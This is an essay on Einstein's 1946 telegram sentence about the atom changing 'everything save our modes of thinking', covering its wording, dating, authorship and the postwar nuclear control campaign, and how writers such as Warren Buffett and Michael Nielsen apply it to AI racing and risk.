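# Einstein's "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and its use in debates about AI

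## The 1946 telegram and its wording

In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, asking for money to educate the public about the atomic bomb. It included the sentence "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking" ("save" here means "except"). People who worry about advanced AI (existing or future systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work) now quote or adapt the sentence. Some use it to argue for new institutions, and others only to warn. Several versions are in circulation, and Einstein probably never wrote some of them.

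### Background

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on August 6 and 9, 1945. Six years earlier, at the urging of the refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, Einstein (1939) had written to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning that Germany might develop an atomic bomb and suggesting a similar American effort. Einstein came to regret the letter. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would never have lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb (quoted in *Time*).

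After the war, many of the scientists who had built the bomb organized to tell the public what it could do and to press for control of it. Their groups needed money. In an interview excerpted in UC San Diego's *After the War*, Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that Szilard wanted a separate organization of distinguished scientists to raise funds and persuaded Einstein to lead it.

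That organization was the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. According to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*, it aimed to educate the public about the dangers of nuclear weapons, and its members believed that cooperative institutions could control atomic energy safely. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* describes the Committee as the fundraising and policymaking arm of the atomic scientists' movement, and the telegram as its first appeal for funds. Much of the money it raised went to other groups that did the educating, including the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

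### The text

The main contemporary source for the telegram is a *New York Times* report of May 25, 1946. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, a Danish peace chronology, transcribes the report. The newspaper printed the telegram's opening and broke off with an ellipsis. Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023) quotes the telegram's request for money.

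The telegram opens by warning of a crisis "as yet unperceived by those possessing power" over great decisions. The signers must have meant that leaders had missed the bomb's political meaning, since American leaders already knew the weapon was terrible. They had used it twice, and within weeks of the telegram their government would put a plan for international control to the United Nations. The rest of the text supports this reading.

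The famous sentence comes next, and people usually quote it only as far as "modes of thinking", leaving out "and we thus drift toward unparalleled catastrophe." The word "thus" makes the sentence an argument that disaster follows because the bomb has changed the conditions under which nations live while their habits of judgment have stayed the same. "Drift" implies that this can happen without anyone wanting it. Readers who see only the first half miss the inference from unchanged thinking to catastrophe, which is the part that needs defending.

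"Everything" is also stronger than what Einstein had told an interviewer six months earlier. In the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, in a passage reproduced by the reference site Today in Science History, he said that "the release of atomic energy has not created a new problem." It had "merely made more urgent" the need to solve the old problem of war. He did not expect an atomic war to wipe out civilization, though he thought it might kill two thirds of humanity. The two statements are compatible, because an old problem can become so dangerous that the old ways of living with it no longer work. But the telegram was a fund-raising appeal, so "changed everything" is better read alongside the interview as evidence of how far Einstein thought the bomb broke with the past.

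The third part explains why scientists were the ones writing. "We scientists who released this immense power," the signers wrote, have "an overwhelming responsibility" in a "life-and-death struggle" to turn the atom to mankind's benefit. The claim fits the co-signers better than it fits Einstein, who had done no work on the bomb itself. The *Times* named four members of the Committee who signed with him:

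- Hans Bethe of Cornell University, who had played a major role in developing the bomb at Los Alamos.
- Leo Szilard, of the Manhattan Project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, a pioneer of the nuclear reactor (then called an atomic pile).
- Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate at Chicago and former director of the atomic research center at Columbia University.
- Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, and was president of the American Physical Society.

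The newspaper added in a single line that the Federation of American Scientists "also joined in the appeal," without explaining what joining involved.

The telegram ended with a request for $200,000, which the Committee needed "at once" for a nationwide campaign to warn people that "a new type of thinking is essential if mankind is to survive" and to reach "higher levels." The Committee's response to leaders who did not perceive a crisis was therefore to appeal to the public. The passages that the *Times* and Open Culture print contain no proposal for a treaty or institution and no definition of the new type of thinking.

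Recipients defined the phrase for themselves. Their replies survive because Einstein's Committee files passed after his death to a colleague at Princeton and then to the chemist Linus Pauling, whose papers Oregon State University holds, as the university's *Dear Professor Einstein* recounts. Mrs. Willard Durham sent $500 for a campaign that she understood to concern "international civilian control" of atomic energy, and that she credited to the Federation rather than to the Committee (*Durham, Mrs. Willard, May 23, 1946*). She may have read about international control in the part of the telegram that the newspaper left out, or she may have known of it already. U.G. Moore sent $25 from Seattle, blamed the recurring crises on "the profit motive" and recommended consumer cooperatives (*Moore, U.G., May 23, 1946*). A donor in Los Angeles, whose letter is in the same collection, sent $200 and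 saw "basically a moral problem" with special duties for the churches. Three letters from a large file can't show what most donors thought, but they do show that within a day or two the phrase could attract people with quite different programs. A month later, Einstein explained in the *New York Times Magazine* that he meant political thinking about how to prevent war.

### The date

Reference works date the telegram from the *Times* report of May 25, which said that Einstein had issued his appeal "yesterday." Today in Science History therefore gives May 24, while the quotation site WIST (2004) gives the newspaper's date, May 25.

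The donors' letters show that both dates are too late. Durham wrote on May 23 in reply to "your telegram of May 22." Moore reported the same day that Western Union had telephoned the message through that morning. Rosenfeld (1946) wrote from Cleveland on May 24 that he had answered the telegram "yesterday morning," then shown it around at lunch and collected another $70, which he credited to the telegram. At least some copies therefore went out on May 22, or early on May 23 at the latest. Only Durham names the 22nd, but the other two letters are consistent with that date. The 24th is probably the day the Committee released the text to the press. Sending the telegram to several hundred recipients may also have taken more than one day.

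Beardsley (1946), *Telegram to Einstein, Albert, May 1, 1946*, was probably sent on May 31, not around the catalogue date. In it, Beardsley told Einstein that his "telegraphic appeal" had stirred a local committee in Los Angeles, and invited him to address a mass meeting there on June 11. The catalogue date would move the appeal back to April. But the telegram's header gives the day of sending as 31, and April has no 31st. The header also carries the code for a night letter, which Western Union delivered the next morning. A telegram sent on May 31 would have reached Princeton early on June 1, so the most likely explanation is a wrong month in the receiving stamp or in its transcription. The Los Angeles letter of May 23 supports this, since its writer describes a committee there as still forming.

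### Who wrote it

Einstein treated the telegram as his own. The *Times* called it a personal appeal, and in his article that June he referred to "a recent message of mine." He clearly endorsed the wording, but the evidence does not establish whether he wrote it himself.

Szilard is an obvious candidate, since the Committee was his idea. Another is Harold Oram, a professional fundraiser who had founded his own firm in 1939. SNAC, an archival directory, lists the Committee among his clients (*Oram, Harold L., 1907-1990*). Its description of his firm's papers credits him with fundraising innovations including the telegram campaign (*Records, 1938-1992*). Oram signed a letter to Einstein as "Campaign Director" on June 7, about two weeks after the appeal went out (Oram 1946, *Typescript*).

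Urey's correspondence at UC San Diego shows Oram's later methods. In October 1946 he offered to run a campaign for $1,000,000 and to prepare appeals "by mail, telegram, and printed literature," none of which would go out without the Committee's approval. He also offered copies of the appeals sent before the Committee's incorporation that August, which suggests that his firm had handled those too. In March 1948 he drafted a fundraising letter for Urey to sign, which closes with the hope that atomic energy will develop "for the benefit of mankind and not for our destruction." That wording nearly repeats a phrase from the 1946 telegram.

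That echo does not establish that Oram wrote the telegram. He could have been copying a line by Einstein or Szilard, or the wording may have been the Committee's stock phrasing, since Einstein's 1946 greeting to the Los Angeles meeting also refers to harnessing atomic energy "for benefit of mankind." Oram's known practice makes it plausible that he drafted or edited the telegram, but none of these documents identifies its author.

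### How the wording changed

Small errors in quoting the telegram began early. Time's *Science*, reporting on the appeal that summer, described mankind as moving toward "a higher level" where the telegram has "higher levels." Teaching Social Studies has "and thus we drift" instead of "and we thus drift." Neither error changes the meaning.

Modern versions often change more of the wording, such as "everything has changed except our thinking." Replacing "save" with "except" is harmless, but dropping "modes of" is less so. A mode of thinking is a habit or method, and Einstein meant particular political habits, above all seeking security through national armaments. "Our thinking" could mean anything from foreign policy to intelligence. Such versions are fair paraphrases if they are not put in quotation marks.

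Today in Science History attributes the variation in wording to different translations of a German original. It cites no German text, and the recipients got the telegram in English. Einstein may well have drafted something in German first, but a German original is not needed to explain "except," which any editor might substitute for the old-fashioned "save."

Another version appears in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, which has Einstein declaring, as chairman of the Committee, that "we shall require a substantially new manner of thinking" if mankind is to survive. The ending matches the telegram, and the rest reads like a rewording of it. It could be a translation, a loose paraphrase or a separate remark, but without a dated original there is no way to tell which. The wording with a firm source is "a new type of thinking is essential." It was already a stock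 quotation by 1948, when a newspaper reviewer used it to recommend a book on avoiding a third world war. That review survives in Urey's papers at UC San Diego.

The best-known saying linked to the telegram is that no one can solve problems "with the same thinking we used when we created them." WIST lists it with five close variants, all without a source, and suggests that they may derive from the phrase "a new type of thinking." Today in Science History finds no known source for a common version of the saying and notes its resemblance to the 1946 appeal. It is reasonable to guess that the saying came from the telegram, but neither site produces an intermediate text that would confirm this, and the saying should not be attributed to Einstein.

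According to the telegram, the world changed and habits of thought failed to keep up. The popular line makes a different claim, that the thinking that caused a problem is for that reason unfit to solve it. Einstein and his co-signers did not argue this in the passages that survive in print, since physics produced the bomb and they were not asking anyone to give up physics. The popular line is also doubtful as a general rule, because engineers regularly fix engineering mistakes. When applied to AI, the telegram's sentence casts suspicion on the habits of governments and citizens, whereas the popular line casts it on the technical thinking of the people who build the systems, including those who hope to make them safe through more research of the same kind.

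## What "new thinking" meant for nuclear weapons, and what came of it

The telegram called for "a new type of thinking" without defining it. A week later, on May 29, Daniel Schwarz (1946), an editor in the Sunday department of the *New York Times*, wrote to Einstein to propose an article on "what kind of thinking you believe is necessary in this world," which would also explain why the Committee needed the money. Einstein agreed, and the *New York Times Magazine* published it on June 23 as an interview by the journalist Michael Amrine.

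### Einstein's answer

Einstein, in *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, compared mankind to a species whose habitat has changed and which has to adapt to survive. He began with secrecy. The United States was ahead for the moment, but it had "no lasting secret," because any group that questioned nature patiently enough would get the same answers. He guessed that several nations might have bombs in five years. (The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and Britain in 1952.)

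There was also no defence, and scientists knew of no field of research that promised an adequate one. Radar could not stop the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, and no later defence would stop every weapon. A single rocket with an atomic warhead would leave Minneapolis looking like Nagasaki. Einstein had no patience with an Army department that was studying underground factories and cities stretched out into "ribbons."

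Einstein therefore thought that armies could no longer protect a nation, as they once had "to some extent." Only law could, and that required a world authority and eventually a world state. He argued that nations needed this authority for survival, not for the sake of brotherhood. He also thought they couldn't arm in the meantime as insurance, because bombs and secrets created distrust that would prevent agreement. In an undated text that Vassar College (2025) has put online, he described how this distrust grows. Each side's precautions threaten the other, which reacts almost automatically, and each then sees the other's moves as an attempt to rule the earth.

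The weak step in Einstein's argument is from "no defence" to "armaments cannot give security." Weapons can protect a country by stopping an attack or by deterring one with the threat of ruinous retaliation, and his evidence about radar and rockets bears only on the first. Others were already thinking about deterrence. At Yale, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) had circulated a draft, *Atomic Power and World Order*, in February, with a chapter on what the bomb implied for military policy. Bernard Brodie soon became known for the view that armed forces now existed to avert wars rather than win them.

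In *Atomic War or Peace*, an article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, Einstein (1947) wrote that the United States must make and stockpile bombs to deter any other country that had them. He also wanted it to promise never to use them first. This position is hard to reconcile with his 1946 remark that a country cannot plan for war and peace at the same time. Accepting that armaments can deter also means that his argument for world government has to rest on the claim that deterrence will eventually fail.

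The world government he had in mind was a specific one. In November 1945, as *Time* reported, he had proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found it together, commit all their military strength to it, and let the Soviet Union write the first draft of the constitution, since it alone of the three lacked the bomb. By 1947 Einstein had filled in more of the plan:

- Members would pool their forces and keep only local police.
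- Citizens would elect the representatives by secret ballot, but members would not have to meet any other democratic standard.
- The authority would deal with security and, if possible, nothing else.
- No member could secede. Einstein conceded that this created a risk of civil war.
- If the Soviet Union refused to join, the others would start without it, keep no military secrets, and admit Soviet observers to every session.

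Einstein saw "great peril" in starting a world government without the Russians. He accepted that risk because he believed world government was coming anyway, and the only question was how. Either nations would set it up by agreement, or the victor of another world war would impose it and maintain it by force.

International control of atomic energy was a much smaller aim than world government. It would put dangerous materials and plants under an international authority, but nations would keep their armies. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued in a statement quoted by Teaching Social Studies that controls were urgent because world government would not arrive in time. Einstein favoured both, but the movement put more and more of its effort into control.

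### The campaign

Einstein thought that money for educating the public would lead to a treaty, because American negotiators in New York or Moscow ultimately depended on decisions that people made "in the village square." He expected scientists to explain the facts to citizens, who would discuss them in churches, schools and town meetings. An aroused public would then give its government the backing to offer a binding agreement.

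The theory had some recent evidence behind it. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) recounts how atomic scientists fought the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which they thought would hand atomic research to the military. Letters poured into Congress, and by December the bill was dead. The scientists then campaigned for the McMahon Act, which set up a civilian commission. President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. But this success was fragile. When news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, letters supporting the McMahon bill dwindled almost overnight, and the final act included the death penalty for deliberate leaks. The success was also a domestic one, since American voters could pressure congressmen but not the Soviet government, whose consent any international agreement needed.

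The movement's output was large. According to Drueding, the National Committee on Atomic Information, which worked through churches, unions and women's organizations, had sold 30,000 copies of one leaflet by June 1946. The scientists' paperback *One World or None* sold more than 100,000. The Emergency Committee issued leaflets, put on lectures and radio broadcasts, and backed early documentaries about the bomb (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, *Once More Into the Breach*, 2021).

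In November 1946 the Committee raised its fundraising target from $200,000 to $1,000,000 to inform the public of six "statements of fact," printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). Several were technical: bombs would become cheap and more destructive, other nations could rediscover the processes, and no military defence was in sight. But the list also included claims that atomic war would "surely destroy our civilization" and that international control was the only solution. These were forecasts and political judgements, on which scientists had no special authority. A year earlier, Einstein himself had not expected an atomic war to wipe out civilization. Later, under anti-communist pressure, leaders of the movement circulated memos asking members to keep political opinions separate from scientific facts.

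The appeals drew thousands of letters. A Portland man facing unemployment sent a dollar with his, which is in Oregon State University's collection. It is hard to establish how much the Committee raised in total, but money was short by December 1947. That month, a scientists' education group in Berkeley wrote to Urey about the "limited funds" for its work, in a letter now at UC San Diego.

The Committee's morale failed before its money ran out. *Time*'s *Atomic Age* (1947) described the trustees as "unhappy" when they met in the summer of 1947 to review their first year. Urey saw no progress at the United Nations and expected none. He predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of bombs within eight years, and that war would then be inevitable. By the end of 1948 the Committee had concluded that educating mankind about the atom was a long-range task, unsuited to an emergency body.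 Accusations of disloyalty also hurt the movement. Edward Condon, who had co-signed the telegram, faced hearings before the House Committee on Un-American Activities.

The Committee dissolved in September 1951, according to SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*. Its remaining money went to the *Bulletin*, although Einstein had wanted to give it to the Quakers. He thought they had kept a supranational outlook, while the *Bulletin* had settled for providing neutral information.

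### The attempt at international control

The American government had begun to develop a plan before the telegram went out. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which took advice from a board chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board's work, published as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

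Its main architect was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. He wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to run the whole nuclear industry itself, from the mines to the power plants. The Authority would also do research, to keep its staff up to date and attract good scientists. The board hoped to "denature" fissile material, or contaminate it so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Drueding reports that many scientists thought this too easy to reverse. A review committee warned against counting on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that nobody had built plants to reverse it.

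Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Oppenheimer reacted by saying "We're lost." The Baruch Plan of June 14, 1946 kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. He also wanted atomic bombs stockpiled at bases for use against aggressors, but even the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the bases were too obviously aimed at the Soviet Union.

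Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that nations pledge not to make, keep or use nuclear weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months. He refused to give up the veto. By June 25 nine of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch, the Soviet Union and Poland opposed him, and the Netherlands was undecided.

The two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. Gromyko wanted the bombs gone before a system of control was developed, so the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise. Baruch wanted the controls first, so the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to a body whose decisions it could not block while the Americans still had their bombs. Each government had ordinary national security reasons for refusing the other's plan. Einstein was complaining about this way of thinking,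 but the dispute also shows how hard it was for either government to abandon it alone.

It didn't help that the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini atoll on July 1, in the middle of the negotiations. The one moment of agreement came on September 26, when a scientific committee that included Soviet members found no technical barrier to effective control, though it took no position on whether control was politically possible. The scientists' groups had nearly given up by March 1947, and the UN commission declared a deadlock in the spring of 1948.

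A softer plan might have done better. Lilienthal noted in his journal that Baruch's circle talked about "preparing the American people for a refusal by Russia," which suggests they didn't expect to succeed. Einstein also blamed America, complaining in the 1946 article that it had used UN procedure to outvote the Russians on occasions when they were right. But by 1947 he had concluded that Soviet leaders rejected supranational control on principle, because they feared their social system would not survive it. If he was right, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would probably have failed whoever presented it.

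### Objections at the time

American critics mostly said that world government could not be achieved. Sumner Welles, a former under secretary of state who had helped plan the United Nations, answered Einstein in the *Atlantic* in January 1946. He thought the Soviet Union would not accept one and that the United Nations was the practical course. Others worried that talk of a different world body would discredit the United Nations before it had begun to work.

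Walter Isaacson's biography *Einstein* (2007) quotes Oppenheimer's objection that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it is to set up a federal authority over societies with deeply different values. Isaacson answers that the Civil War also shows the danger of leaving military power with the states. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Oppenheimer's doubt that such an authority could be created. William Golden, who consulted Einstein for a report to Secretary of State George Marshall, found him full of "almost childlike hope" and vague about details. John Rankin, a congressman from Mississippi, called the plan the Communist line.

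Einstein usually replied that his critics were not the realists. If world government was unrealistic, he said in 1948, the only realistic prospect was "wholesale destruction of man by man." This shows at most that world government is necessary, not that it is possible. *Time* made a similar complaint in 1947, noting that the Committee had defended world government as realistic with little more than an estimate of how many people an atomic war would kill. Einstein gave a better answer in *Atomic War or Peace*, where he argued that the Russians tend to resist a thing until it happens and then adapt to it, so a security system that visibly posed no threat to them might draw them in. Nobody tried this, so we can't know whether it would have worked.

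In 1947, four Soviet scientists objected to the world state in an open letter entitled "Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions." As Isaacson recounts, they called it a "flamboyant signboard" for capitalist monopolies and attacked Einstein for suggesting that other countries could go ahead without the Soviet Union. Einstein replied by restating his own socialist sympathies, but he told them not to blame capitalism for every social and political evil. He warned that any government can decay into tyranny, above all one that controls information as well as the army. He answered the charge about monopolies more directly in his *Atlantic* article of the same period, writing that the struggle for power between East and West would probably continue even if every Western country turned socialist but kept its sovereignty.

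The philosopher Bertrand Russell shared Einstein's goal but disagreed about how to reach it. That November, Russell (1947) wrote to Einstein that he had no hope the Soviet government would be reasonable, and that the one slender hope of peace "lies in frightening Russia." Einstein thought fear only increased the danger of war.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Gorbachev

Eight years later, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, Einstein and Russell were able to work together again. This was possible because of what *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) describes as a shared pacifism that allowed for a justified war in exceptional cases. Einstein signed Russell's statement shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell released it in London on July 9.

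"We have to learn to think in a new way," Russell and Einstein (1955) wrote in the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, and this time they defined the phrase. People had to ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for everyone, instead of how their own side could win, because victory was no longer possible. The signers still thought that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty," and they doubted that a ban on hydrogen bombs would hold once war broke out. But their resolution only urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not further their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully, which a government could agree to while keeping its army and even its bombs.

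The Manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. In the article that Teaching Social Studies reprints, the historian Lawrence Wittner says that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev modelled his "new thinking" of the 1980s on the Manifesto, and that this new thinking ended the Cold War and brought substantial nuclear disarmament. Gorbachev did share the Manifesto's view that neither side could make itself safe by frightening the other. But economic decline and the cost of the arms race pushed him in the same direction, so the Manifesto probably deserves less credit than Wittner gives it. The cuts came through treaties between sovereign states.

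### Was the sentence right about nuclear weapons?

The strongest forecasts of the 1940s were wrong. Einstein wrote in 1946 that without cooperation in place of military competition "we face certain disaster," and Urey thought war inevitable once the Soviet Union could make bombs. The Soviet Union had them by 1949. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, more than eighty years ago, even though there is no world government.

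Defenders of the sentence can reply that thinking did change. Leaders came to treat nuclear weapons as a way to deter attack rather than as weapons to use. They also signed treaties, and the public pressure Einstein had counted on seems to have helped. Mian and colleagues credit scientists' campaigns with a part in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, and in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They are campaigning physicists themselves, so they may overrate the effect, but the sequence of public alarm, expert testimony and agreement is close to what Einstein described. The 1972 treaty vindicates him in an odd way, because he had argued that nations could not be safe when there was no defence, and the two superpowers agreed to stay nearly defenceless on the theory that neither would then dare to strike first.

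This reply leaves a problem for Einstein's argument either way. If deterrence and arms control count as new thinking, then it needed no supranational authority, and Einstein was wrong about the remedy. If they don't count, because nations still seek security through national armaments, then the old thinking has lasted for eighty years without the catastrophe, and the inference marked by "thus" in the telegram looks much weaker.

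His remaining claim is that deterrence will eventually fail, and some of the evidence supports it. He was right that the secret would not last. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, though they took decades to get them, not the few years he had feared. According to Mian and colleagues, the world had about 10,000 operational and reserve warheads in 2021, and almost 2,000 of them were ready for launch at short notice. There have also been false alarms. In November 1979 a training program caused American warning computers to display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Nobody launched in either case, which could be read as proof that the safeguards work, though in 1983 a good deal depended on Petrov's judgement.

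Eighty years without a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the chance of nuclear war were the same every year. At 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be under 2 percent, so the record is good evidence that the yearly risk has been below 5 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be about 45 percent, so the record can hardly rule out a risk of that size. Over another century, a risk of 1 percent a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not.

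## How the sentence is applied to AI

The best documented case of someone applying Einstein's sentence to AI comes from Warren Buffett's remarks at Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting on May 6, 2023. Buffett, the investor who ran the company until the end of 2025, has long feared nuclear war. Before applying the sentence to AI, he said that the United States had built the atomic bomb for very good reason, but asked whether unleashing that ability was good "for the next 200 years of the world."

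### Buffett's warning

In *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb*, Mollman (2023) reports that Buffett applied Einstein's sentence to AI. Buffett recalled Einstein saying that the bomb changed everything but how men think, and said AI "can change everything in the world except how men think and behave." Al-Sibai's *Warren Buffett Compares AI to the Atom Bomb* includes the end of the remark, "and that's a big step to take." Bill Gates had shown Buffett ChatGPT three months earlier. Buffett thought it was amazing, but it worried him because "we won't be able to un-invent it."

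Buffett returned to the comparison in CNBC's *Warren Buffett* (2026), a television special dated January 13. CNBC made the program from previously unseen interviews, so he may have said it earlier. Yahoo Finance's *Warren Buffett Compares AI Risks To Those Posed By Nuclear Weapons* reports his complaint that even the smartest people in AI "say they don't know where it's going." He said Columbus could at least turn back, but "the genie is out of the bottle." This time he gave Einstein's words as "This changes everything in the world except how people think."

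That is a paraphrase, and Yahoo Finance wrongly dates the original to the Second World War. Both of Buffett's versions leave out the drift toward catastrophe, so his listeners have to draw that conclusion themselves. He also broadened "modes of thinking" to include how people behave.

The change of verb in the 2023 version matters more. Einstein wrote that the atom *has* changed everything save our modes of thinking, which describes a lag that people might overcome, and he was raising money to help them do it. Buffett said that AI *can* change everything except how men think and behave, which sounds like a permanent fact about human beings. If he meant it literally, a campaign for a new type of thinking would be a waste of money. The claim is also odd when applied to AI, because people ask AI systems for advice and sometimes take it, which they could never do with a bomb.

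Buffett is just as bleak about nuclear history. He said on CNBC that people have thought about the bomb ever since, and that "the only progress they've made" is that the number of countries with one has gone from one to "eight, going on nine." He leaves out the treaties that limited testing and missile defences.

Buffett offered no institutional remedy for AI in either set of remarks. On nuclear weapons he at least named a goal, saying he would spend his fortune in five seconds if it could get three countries permanently "out of the nuclear game," though he didn't believe that money could solve the problem. On AI he sounded resigned. "It's gonna be done by somebody," he told shareholders in 2024, as Quartz reported. By July 2026 he had revealed that he was behind Berkshire's $31 billion bet on Google, according to *Buffett says AI giants are 'playing a game they don't want to* (Osmonbekov,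 2026). The investment is consistent with the warning, since Berkshire could not have stopped AI by staying out. But every participant in a race can justify joining it by saying that somebody will do it anyway.

### Other uses, and some resemblances

Few people who write about the risks of AI seem to quote the sentence directly. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who helped invent public-key cryptography, does so in *The Technological Imperative for Ethical Evolution*. He quotes the telegram word for word, including the ending, to support his claim that the Manhattan Project made ethical decisions essential to the survival of civilization. He then lists AI with climate change, genetic engineering and cyber-technology as further reasons for humanity to speed up its "ethical evolution." For Hellman, then, ethical conduct in general has failed to keep up, and the remedy is personal. According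 to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he wrote the paper for a meeting of Nobel laureates at Lindau in Germany, and it consists largely of stories about times when he behaved unethically or found it hard not to.

Hellman had earlier used the sentence more narrowly. About forty years after the telegram, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, he said the obsolete mode of thinking was about "war, weapons and security," which is close to what Einstein meant. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking National Security*, he applied the sentence to national security in a world that nuclear weapons "and other technological developments" had altered. The Lindau paper covers more technologies but is much less specific about which way of thinking must be abandoned.

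Even in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which inherited the Emergency Committee's remaining money, two articles that might have applied the sentence to AI do not. *Meeting Einstein's challenge* (Holt, 2015) quotes the telegram in discussing nuclear weapons, and takes the new thinking to mean giving up competition and preparation for war in favour of cooperation. *Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025) presents an issof the magazine on AI and misinformation without mentioning Einstein.

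Robert Wright comes closer to the telegram without quoting it. In the opening chapter of *The God Test*, Wright (2026) argues that reconciling AI with human happiness and freedom will take "a big reorientation of human thought." He expects AI to be the most abrupt transformation in the history of the species, and complains that few powerful people seem inclined to reckon with its size. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast about the book, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss his remedy, which combines new forms of international governance with a wider moral and cognitive perspective. Both parts resemble Einstein's ideas, but that doesn't show that Wright got them from him.

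Other writers only compare AI with the bomb. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had likened the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons and suggested that the United States and China might work together on it. The same article quotes a warning by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and his co-authors that AI brings "an entirely novel element of mystery, risk and surprise." Both statements are about unknown danger, and neither includes Einstein's complaint that habits of thought have stayed the same.

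A more distantly related idea compares humanity to a child with a dangerous toy. *Four Quotes on Transformative Technology*, an online collection, includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of people facing superintelligence to small children playing with a bomb. Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology* compares humanity to a 16-year-old with a new licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. These comparisons are about immaturity, whereas Einstein worried that the experienced statesmen of 1946 had gained their experience in a world where armies could still protect a country.

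Discussions of AI also cite the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2009 remark that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. It makes a similar point, that people's power has grown faster than their ability to handle it. But Wilson blamed emotions that evolved over a very long time and that no publicity campaign will alter, whereas Einstein blamed habits he thought people could unlearn. Wilson also named institutions as a separate failing. Someone who agrees with him would put less effort into changing minds and more into designing institutions that work for people as they are. Buffett's "how men think and behave" is arguably closer to Wilson's view than to Einstein's.

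### The argument in four steps

Taken together, these uses suggest an argument with four steps, although Buffett stated only the first two:

1. Advanced AI changes what is at stake when people compete or make mistakes.
2. Decision makers keep habits that they formed when the stakes were lower, such as racing their rivals and learning from accidents.
3. The mismatch leads to disaster without anyone choosing it.
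4. People therefore need new ways of thinking and new institutions.

The argument holds even if AI does not change "everything," as long as there is a serious chance that a mistake with AI could be far worse than the mistakes people are used to. Charlie Munger, Buffett's vice chairman, doubted even this in 2023, telling the same meeting that "old-fashioned intelligence works pretty well." His remark now looks wrong about what AI can do, but how dangerous AI will be is still disputed. Goudarzi quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds "nowhere near a consensus view" about the next decade of AI.

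Learning from accidents is often a good habit, and the physicist Michael Nielsen explains when it works in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), which makes much the same case as the telegram in his own terms. One of his examples is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several crashed, buyers stayed away and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. The danger was immediate and obvious, and it fell on the customers. Markets did far worse with leaded petrol and with CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, because the harm was slow, hard to see and spread across everyone. Nielsen thinks the worst risks from AI belong with these. A system could be extremely dangerous without appearing so, and sales of harmless early systems pay for later ones that may not be harmless. The first serious accident might also leave nobody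 able to learn from it.

The CFC case counts against the argument as well as for it, because it shows that people sometimes change old habits before a catastrophe. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out, and Nielsen says that people have generally responded better to threats they expected to be worse. He is less hopeful about AI because people can't agree on how large the threat is, and some companies have an interest in prolonging the disagreement.

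The habit of racing is easier to document. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) quotes the scientific director of a major AI institution, who said that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than people, "yet we collectively race forward." Nielsen's explanation for racing despite the danger is that the companies that grow fastest will come to dominate, so safety work will flourish only where it helps growth, however good the intentions of the staff. Buffett described a similar trap in July 2026 when he said that the AI giants were "playing a game they don't want to play," though he meant their spending of hundreds of billions of dollars, not safety.

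### Two developers

Suppose two companies are each developing an AI system that they aren't sure they can control. Each can slow down to do more safety work, or race. The invented numbers below show how much one company values each outcome. The middle column applies if it mainly fears being left behind, and the right-hand column if it would like to win.

| Outcome | Company that fears losing | Company that wants to win |
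|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
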